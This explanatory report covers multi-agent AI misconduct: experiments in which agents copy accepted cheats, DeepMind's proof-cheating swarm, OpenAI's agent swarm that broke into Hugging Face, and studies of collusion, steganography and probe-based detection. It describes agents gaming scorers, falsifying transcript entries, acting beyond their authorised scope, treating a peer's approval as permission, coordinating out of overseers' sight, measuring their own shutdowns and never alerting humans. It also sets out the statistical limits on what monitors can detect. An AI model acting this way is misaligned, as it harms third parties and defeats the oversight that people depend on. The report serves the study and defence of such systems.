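When Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, much as prover-mu did. But they also learn a working method from the record, and they still know it after a rejection.

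Vaid then had honest teammates post a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted.

A second objector reduced cheating further. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Where the objection appeared also seemed to matter. When an honest agent's refusal appeared as a note above its code in the accepted record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

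The closest parallel to DeepMind's swarm is a set of networks with 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always worked honestly. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. In this setting, warnings from agents with no power over the others therefore prevented more than half of the cheating.

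Vaid suggests that the objectors in DeepMind's swarm failed partly because they spoke up after the system had accepted the cheat. The library contained only accepted proofs, so an agent that discovered the cheat there could not have objected sooner.

Better-timed warnings would probably have led fewer agents to take up cheating, but they might not have saved the contest. Nine exploiters could have taken all 34 problems by submitting an average of fewer than four fake proofs each. A warning can persuade undecided agents, but agents that have already chosen to cheat can still submit fakes.

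Vaid's percentages may not carry over directly, because honest code could never pass in Vaid's experiments, while DeepMind's agents had already solved 37 problems honestly. Of the 38 DeepMind agents that knew about the cheat, 14 (37%) used it, far below Vaid's 94%. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though it had explicit instructions on how to refuse. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

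Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing an agent may therefore work fairly well against this kind of cheating, although Das and colleagues found that notes could pass on other harmful goals very effectively.

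### Giving the objectors power

DeepMind has since tested what happens when agents can act on their objections. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) covers the follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (4 December 2026). The study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most of the agents ran on newer Gemini 4 models. The researchers carried out more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

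Without the new powers, which included juries of agents that could impose sanctions, fake proofs made up between 44% and 50% of all proofs. The share in the original run was 48% (34 of 71), so that result no longer looks like a fluke. With the powers, the swarm retracted every fake proof and expelled every offender. It did not punish any honest agents in those tests, and nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another. This is much better evidence for containment by peers than the first study, because the deviants lost their access and the agents reversed the effects.

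If around half the agents cheated and coordinated, they could take over the juries and use them to remove honest members. Independent juries and juries made up of designated "police" agents resisted this better.

A hypothetical jury shows why the size of the coalition matters. If five agents drawn at random decided each case by majority, and cheaters always protected one another, 14 cheaters among 100 agents would control about 2% of juries, and 50 would control half. If only the 38 agents that already knew about the cheat could serve, the 14 cheaters would control about 25%. The other 62 agents couldn't serve as witnesses because they didn't know about the cheat, but they would have been valuable jurors if someone had shown them the evidence.

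The follow-up averaged only five or six simulations per set of conditions. Even six successes out of six would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%, so the evidence for any particular kind of jury is weak. Fake proofs are also easier to judge than most misconduct. A jury that had to decide whether a colleague's unusual method was honest would probably make more mistakes.

Agents may also fail to use the powers they have. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one organisation hosted the system that enforced the rules. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The other agents could have proposed removing members of the cheating organisation, but none did. Offenders later targeted the agents that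 had reported them.

That study used a single model, and its main offender was told to misbehave, so it can't show how common such passivity is. DeepMind's agents may have acted because they could see the fake proofs and were losing credit to the cheaters. Developers who plan to rely on their agents to remove deviants should still test whether the agents will do it, including when the offender controls the complaints process.

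## The Hugging Face attack: 1,200 agents and no report to a human

DeepMind's objectors at least tried to report the cheating. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents knew the attack went beyond anything they had been asked to do, but investigators found none that had tried to tell a person.

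Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what the agents did and why. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts and messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, on which it also published a longer technical report.

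### An impossible test and a message board

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving secret data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of its usual safeguards. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

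Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not lead to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

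The agents found one another while looking for ways to cheat. Those with impossible tasks searched a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and discovered they could use it to leave notes. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task couldn't be done posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

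Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore set out to deceive the scorer, and an agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked, and their search for those records led to the attack.

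The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

### How nine agents in ten came to join

On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Newcomers who found the board during the attack also joined quickly. Many of the 500 or so board users who never took part had presumably finished before the attack or arrived after it, rather than refused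 to join.

Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that the agents often recognised that OpenAI did not intend their own or their peers' behaviour. No agent in these transcripts concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that reasons this way counts as deviant, but the sample is too small to show what share of the 700 did so.

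An AI analyst also sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
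| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them with their own tasks, and fewer joined to help their peers.

Peers may have mattered more as a source of permission. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as an "authorization" and carried on, although the second had no more right to approve the attack than the first. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat more readily after the system had accepted it, whereas this agent went ahead with only a peer's approval.

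### What the agents did for one another

The agents showed their loyalty more clearly by taking risks for the group. Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of completing its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds of others. The volunteer described in its reasoning a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

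These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag in a way that the scorer would penalise. One put its own stake at "maybe already near zero". An agent with more to lose could be less generous. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment removed the experiment from its own run minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. Even so, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took the group's help while avoiding shared work, and explicit trades of favours were rare. Agents running out of budget often passed their notes to others.

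Training may explain some of this. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and believes that the habit of improvising ways to communicate came from that training. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training might also explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. An agent that has learned that messages from colleagues are usually legitimate may not check where a colleague got its authority, so behavior that looks like loyalty may partly be obedience to the wrong party.

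The group also developed rules. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and only the owner of certain shared files could change them. In one case, a team's file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule, looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules didn't always work so well. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none replied in time.

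On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures make it harder for a liar to divide an honest group, but signatures are just as useful to a group that has agreed to do something wrong. The rules mostly determined which agent could take an action, and seldom whether any agent should take it.

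### A veto and a few refusals

One veto did protect an outsider. An agent found login details for an email account on a computer the group had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask politely for access, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). It asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed.

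An agent called 38148C vetoed the unwanted email, and its reasoning included advice to get the data through Hugging Face directly. An agent with that name had also posted the Hugging Face credentials and found the first way to extract private data, so the agent behind the veto had apparently done as much as any other to start the break-in.

Still, a peer with no formal authority prevented an action with a single message. It helped that the first agent already had doubts and asked before it acted, and that it could easily give up the email because the group had other ways to look for the data. Vaid's results also suggest that objections work best before a tactic has succeeded. By the time most agents had to decide about the attack itself, it was already producing results and involved hundreds of peers.

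A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognized a peer was uploading malicious datasets and decided to stay out entirely. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, but gives little detail. Another agent would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

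Neither investigation reports how many agents refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents joined, so at most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Refusing kept an agent from becoming an accomplice, but it barely slowed the attack because hundreds of others took part. To do more, the agents that refused would have had to persuade the others or tell someone who could stop them.

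### Why nobody told a human

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, to search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans to the misconduct or considered doing so. The search returned ten hits, some of them false alarms. Three to six agents, or fewer than one in 200, had briefly considered alerting humans, and none tried to.

The agents had fairly simple reasons for not reporting. One noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them and decided that this wasn't its task. Other agents saw no way to report and did not look for one. One of them recognised a serious breach and asked itself whether it could notify anyone, but answered, "No user." Another decided that it had no way to report outside the system.

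Some agents reported to the board instead. One found a private key in the logs, presumably because of something another agent had done, and called for urgent containment. But no human was reading the board, and the agents reading it were mostly the ones attacking Hugging Face, who were unlikely to stop their own attack.

The group spent days on projects outside its tasks, so "not my task" is a weak excuse for not reporting the attack. The lack of a reporting channel is a better excuse. These agents worked without a user to talk to, and the hotlines that some developers have since created for agents weren't available to them. An agent could have described the attack in its final answer, but an automated scorer would have received it first. But agents in the group had reached the open internet, and one had thought of emailing a stranger about a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*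 (2026) gives an address for security reports. An agent that wanted to warn the company could probably have found a way.

The more basic problem is that almost none of the agents appear to have considered telling a human. The search found no sign of it in more than 99% of the transcripts. A hotline might have helped the few that did consider it, and mentioning the hotline in the agents' instructions might have prompted others to do so. But a hotline that the instructions didn't mention would probably have gone unused.

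Most of the DeepMind agents that knew about the cheat objected. They had a feedback tool, and they had a reason to use it because they were losing credit to the cheaters. The agents on OpenAI's board had a reason to stay silent. Each had its own task, so one agent's success didn't hurt the others, and a method that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. An agent that reported the group would have lost that help and might have had its own run shut down. The two swarms also used different models, so the comparison can't show how much the incentives mattered.

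### Whether the population was mostly aligned

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were no more than 6% of the population. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, so those that never found the board had little chance to see what was happening on it. A developer who knew only the 6% figure might still have called the population mostly aligned and expected the other 94% to object. Wijk and colleagues studied only the agents that did find the board, so nobody knows how the rest would have reacted.

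The participants were also far from a random sample. Agents usually reached the board because they had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 agents would do this, and that all 1,000 of them find the board. If one in 1,000 of the other agents also finds it by chance, the board has 1,000 members that were willing to cheat and 19 that weren't. The group is then 98% deviant, even though 95% of the population is aligned. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen wherever misconduct brings agents together.

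About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, so their circumstances differed more than their characters did. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board and join the attack when their tasks were harder and they had more room to reason. An agent that honestly solved an easy task might have joined the attack if OpenAI had given it an impossible one. If so, the share of deviant agents depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, and testing the model on solvable tasks would reveal little.

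OpenAI's later experiments support this. On ExploitGym, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task, first with the simple instructions it uses for research models and then with the instructions and harness from its products. The product set-up could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. This is encouraging for customers, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It also means that "aligned" described the model together with its instructions, and that the same model could behave much worse in a research environment.

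The model's training had made the problem worse. In a training run that contributed to the model, OpenAI found rising rates of elaborate cheating, some of which was rewarded, and of serious unauthorised communication. Every agent that ran on the model shared whatever habits this produced, so their decisions to join were correlated before they exchanged any messages.

The other 5% of attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, so the problem was not confined to an experimental model. Sol agents seem to have been somewhat less likely to attack, since they produced about 10% of the 1,196 transcripts in the main search for board users but made up only 5% of the attackers. However, they may have had smaller budgets or run at different times, and the percentages are too rough to support much of a comparison.

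### Who stopped the attack, and when

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised board. They could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that this wasn't necessary.

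The agents used the shared software service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt it, which erased the board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave one another messages. They still had the habit because OpenAI had removed the channel but kept running a model that had trained while the earlier board existed.

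The first event to disrupt the attack itself may have been an accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down but don't know which one. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents copied more private data and source code.

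Hugging Face locked those agents out on 13 July. Its own AI models had sorted through security data and linked the signals that exposed the intrusion. The company then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Some agents noticed their access no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers. These defenders worked for the victim, had their own records, and were backed by people who could cut off access, so they were not peers of the attackers.

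When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were still working their way into OpenAI's internal systems.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, 22 days after the June alert. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation, and found out that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

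Stopping one model's agents would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. The false note in the invented refund example likewise let new agents continue what earlier ones had started.

OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning but weren't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened, so the estimate may be too optimistic. The June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a run continue.

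A new rule addresses that problem more directly. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing a test does little harm, so the rule is workable even with many false alarms.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation left out the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and any attacks on targets unrelated to Hugging Face. The finding that no agent told a human therefore covers less than a week of activity on one main board, and some agents in the wider affair may have behaved differently.

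OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

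OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion, but later found that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. An unknown share of these transcripts end too early, and an agent might well have used its final answer to confess or complain. A few reports could therefore be missing, though OpenAI's detailed account of how it discovered the attack doesn't mention any.

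Agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, hoping to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, but they can't rule out falsification that was too good to notice. Falsified entries are a bigger problem for estimates of misconduct than for the finding about reporting, since an agent that had contacted a human would have little reason to hide it from the scorer.

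The investigators' hardest problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the Sol agents that analysed them wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified entries, so the search for agents that thought of alerting humans may have missed some too. Deception by the analysts was a more serious worry because Sol had also taken part in the attack, but Wijk and colleagues found no case of it.

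Sol tended to adopt the attackers' perspective. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The first analyst to summarise this did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board.

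## Agents that collude through hidden or improvised messages

During the attack on Hugging Face, agents approved one another's plans in plain language on a message board that no person was reading. Deviant agents could also use steganography, hiding messages inside text or data that looks ordinary. With either method, a colluding pair is harder to contain than two deviants that act separately.

### What a second deviant adds

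An accomplice can approve a deviant's work. Suppose ten agents write software together, and a randomly chosen peer has to approve each change. A lone deviant always gets an honest reviewer. If there are two deviants, each has a one-in-nine chance of drawing the other as its reviewer, and over six attempts the chance of this happening at least once is about 51%. If deviants can pick their own reviewers, they can choose each other every time.

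Accomplices can also make a false claim more credible by repeating it. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents scheduled meetings while some members repeated the same falsehood about one agent, for instance that it was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, though the schedule was affected less.

Two deviants can divide a harmful act into parts that look innocent. One might raise a supplier's spending limit as a routine change, and the other might later approve an inflated invoice just below the new limit. A reviewer who sees only one of these steps has little reason to object. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports a finding by Makins and colleagues that divided attacks got past monitors that checked each agent separately, unless the defender knew which agents belonged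 together.

Accomplices can also warn each other of inspections. Gans and Holden argue that rare random audits deter misconduct, but they assume that agents can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit. If the developer inspects one agent in the morning and its accomplice in the afternoon, the first can tell the second to behave.

### How well a message can hide

To detect steganography, an observer can compare what agents write with what they would ordinarily write. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a measure of this difference that comes from the computer scientist Christian Cachin:

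D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Here P(x) is the probability that an agent with nothing to hide writes the text x, Q(x) is the probability that a colluding agent writes it, and the sum covers all possible texts. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and no amount of reading will expose the hidden message. Otherwise D limits what any detector can achieve:

share of colluders caught ≤ false alarm rate + √(D/2).

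For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time have a divergence of about 0.005. After one toss, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can therefore catch the biased coin at most 6% of the time. More tosses help because the bias adds up faster than chance fluctuations do. In 100 tosses, the biased coin gives five extra heads on average, but a fair coin's count is often that far from 50. In 1,600 tosses, the biased coin gives 80 extra heads on average, while a fair coin's count is typically only about 20 away from 800.

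An observer needs about 1,300 tosses to catch a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, if the observer is to succeed nine times in ten with a 1% false alarm rate. A coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time takes about 5,200, because halving the bias cuts the divergence to a quarter and so quadruples the number of samples needed. If each message gives as little evidence as one toss, two colluders could finish a job before anyone has read enough messages to detect them. In OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, agents sent only a few hundred messages each on average.

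Real observers usually have a harder task. The coin example assumes that the observer knows exactly what the bias looks like, but a developer rarely knows how colluders' text differs from ordinary text. Under the simplifying assumption that each message adds its own evidence, Ghanem also shows that the available evidence shrinks at least in proportion to the share of messages the observer sees, so an observer who sees a quarter of the messages would need to watch at least four times as long. The developer also seldom knows which agents to watch. A team of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would raise about 5,000 false alarms.

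Hiding more information in a text generally makes it less ordinary, so colluders that want to exchange long plans are easier to catch than those that need only a brief signal. But a brief signal is sometimes enough. For example, a colluder needs only three bits to tell a group of bidders which of eight companies should win a contract.

### Secret collusion in 2024 and since

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) did much to define this problem for language models. It distinguishes ordinary collusion from secret collusion, in which agents also hide their communication inside messages that look innocent.

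They argued that agents can come to collude secretly without any special wish to deceive. Suppose collusion earns an agent three extra points on its task but loses it ten if it is caught. Open collusion that the monitor always catches leaves the agent seven points worse off, while secret collusion that the monitor never catches leaves it three points better off. Training that rewards higher scores could therefore favour secret collusion over honest work. The advantage disappears if the monitor catches secret collusion at least 30% of the time. A monitor that catches only open collusion may make matters worse by pushing agents towards secret collusion.

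Motwani and colleagues found that the models of the time had limited steganographic ability, though GPT-4 was much better than the others they tested. They also found that paraphrasing every message was not a sufficient defence, because it doesn't remove every possible hidden signal and often makes the agents worse at their task.

Agents have since gained tools and longer memories, and they now work in much larger groups. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year in which language models with coding tools carried out secure forms of steganography. In the paper's own experiments, pairs of publicly downloadable agents invented new ways to signal in a card game. The 2024 finding of limited ability is therefore out of date, though the argument about incentives still applies.

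### Looking for collusion in what agents do

When agents belong to different companies, no company can inspect the others' models, so an observer can see only the agents' messages, tool use and timing. Ghanem designed a detector that looks across many runs for links between what an agent writes and what later happens, such as which supplier wins a contract. It also shuffles the agents' names to see whether the links disappear, and looks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. It then combines these signals into a score, with a threshold set on honest runs to limit false alarms.

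The planned tests simulate procurement, peer review and code review, with 4 to 16 agents and colluders that adapt to the detector over up to eight rounds. Including adaptive colluders is a good choice, because a detector that works only against a fixed scheme may be of little use once colluders know about it. But Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as placeholders for real measurements. The study therefore offers a theory of when detection must fail and a sensible test, but no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

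Nakamura and colleagues examined both what the agents chose and what they wrote. They used cooperative tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, in which a computer can calculate how good each choice was. If two agents consistently do better than the other agents, relative to what each could have achieved, they may be favouring each other. An AI judge separately scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

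In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions got a channel that the rest of the team couldn't see. The researchers repeated this with 19 models and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose judge score rose by at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 (58%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
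| Told to maximise their own joint reward | 15 of 19 (79%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being asked. The first row is weak evidence for this, because any increase above zero counted as an advantage. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still have shown one, and 11 or more of the 19 would have done so by chance about a third of the time. An extra channel also makes legitimate coordination easier. In one published exchange, an agent with ordinary instructions suggested to its partner that they avoid duplicating each other's work. The researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

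Comparing the agents' messages with their actions is more informative. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but often made harmless choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would raise a false alarm in such cases and miss pairs that favour each other without discussing it.

The harm colluders could do also depended on their jobs. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably achieved their aims. Coalitions of only departmental agents often had too few options to do much. A developer with limited capacity for monitoring should therefore focus on the agents that control shared resources.

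### Looking inside the models

A developer that runs all the agents can also examine their internal activations, the numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a test of whether probes can detect collusion. They trained the probes on runs in which a committee of four agents had to choose between two options. In half the runs, two members had instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning.

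AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On new committee cases, detection reached 1.00 for all four models. In the card game, where agents used signals absent from the probes' training data, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. AI judges that read the transcripts couldn't tell colluding runs from honest ones unless they had first seen a few examples of such signalling. A Claude Sonnet model that saw only examples from the probes' committee training data caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

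Probes worked well when the hidden code was new, but they did worse on other kinds of task. Across six new kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false alarm rate. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of almost 3%.

The probes were weakest when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues ran an existing test in which two agents review each other's work but a software fault prevents them from seeing enough of it. Some agents approved the work anyway. Five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them were no better than guessing. Agents explicitly mentioned colluding in their explanations in only two of the 229 suspect rounds. It's unclear how many of the other rounds involved collusion, since poor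 judgement may also lead an agent to approve work it hasn't properly seen.

Mohsin and Rahman give a likely reason for this pattern. In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. They added agents that received the same instructions but refused, and ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. A probe built with NARCBench's method scored 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the model's input.

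An agent that refuses an invitation to collude is a developer's best witness. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, and it flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. A developer that suspended every flagged agent would therefore remove most of its witnesses along with the colluders. It would be better to question the refusers before suspending any flagged agents, because they had the collusion instructions in their context.

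A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the developer can't see them, for example when an outsider has slipped them into a document. Probes can also detect aims that don't come from instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to tend to collude and gave all the agents honest instructions, their best probe separated the two groups with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest runs. Another probe, trained to detect the decision to join in, raised no false alarms in that test but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best version of that probe caught 45% of attempts in the ordinary committee test.

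Mohsin and Rahman also told agents about a scheme and let them decide whether to join. 560 refused, while 1,802 agreed in private or voted for the colluders' option. Only 674 did both, so the number of committed colluders is uncertain. All of these agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, and a stronger or better-trained model might refuse more often. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that most agents will turn down an offer to collude.

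Colluders often gave honest peers nothing to notice. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. Even the best detector the researchers could build from the members' public positions caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. But many of these quiet colluders may not have been fully committed to the plan. By the study's figures, all the colluders voted for their option in only about 14% of quiet attempts, compared with about 78% of attempts in which at least one had argued for it.

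### A public message board that nobody watched

Steganography hides collusion from an observer who reads the agents' messages, but plain language works just as well if nobody reads them. In spring 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's began using the DSE Wiki, an old German website for programmers that anyone could edit. Willison dates their first posts there to 24 May, about two weeks after agents had tried out links on another wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves.

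Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents that used a wiki to trade answers during a timed test. They also discussed ways out of the restricted environment OpenAI had placed them in. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, they agreed on a meeting point, built tools to measure when they were being shut down and left instructions for later agents. Colluding agents can therefore help one another prepare for an intervention even if they never run at the same time.

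ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents posted more than 400 messages a day on average. A simple alert for unusual traffic would have caught this on the first busy day, without probes or statistics. Yet nobody noticed until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The abandoned site had few visitors who might have reported the messages.

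About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, so the agents' account of where they came from is plausible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks and did not disclose it. The AI Incident Database notes that OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication. Volunteers soon found traces of similar activity on other sites. Fortune (2026) describes agents, apparently also built by OpenAI, that posted messages and shared data on several more websites. Disclosure would probably have led other website owners to check their records sooner.

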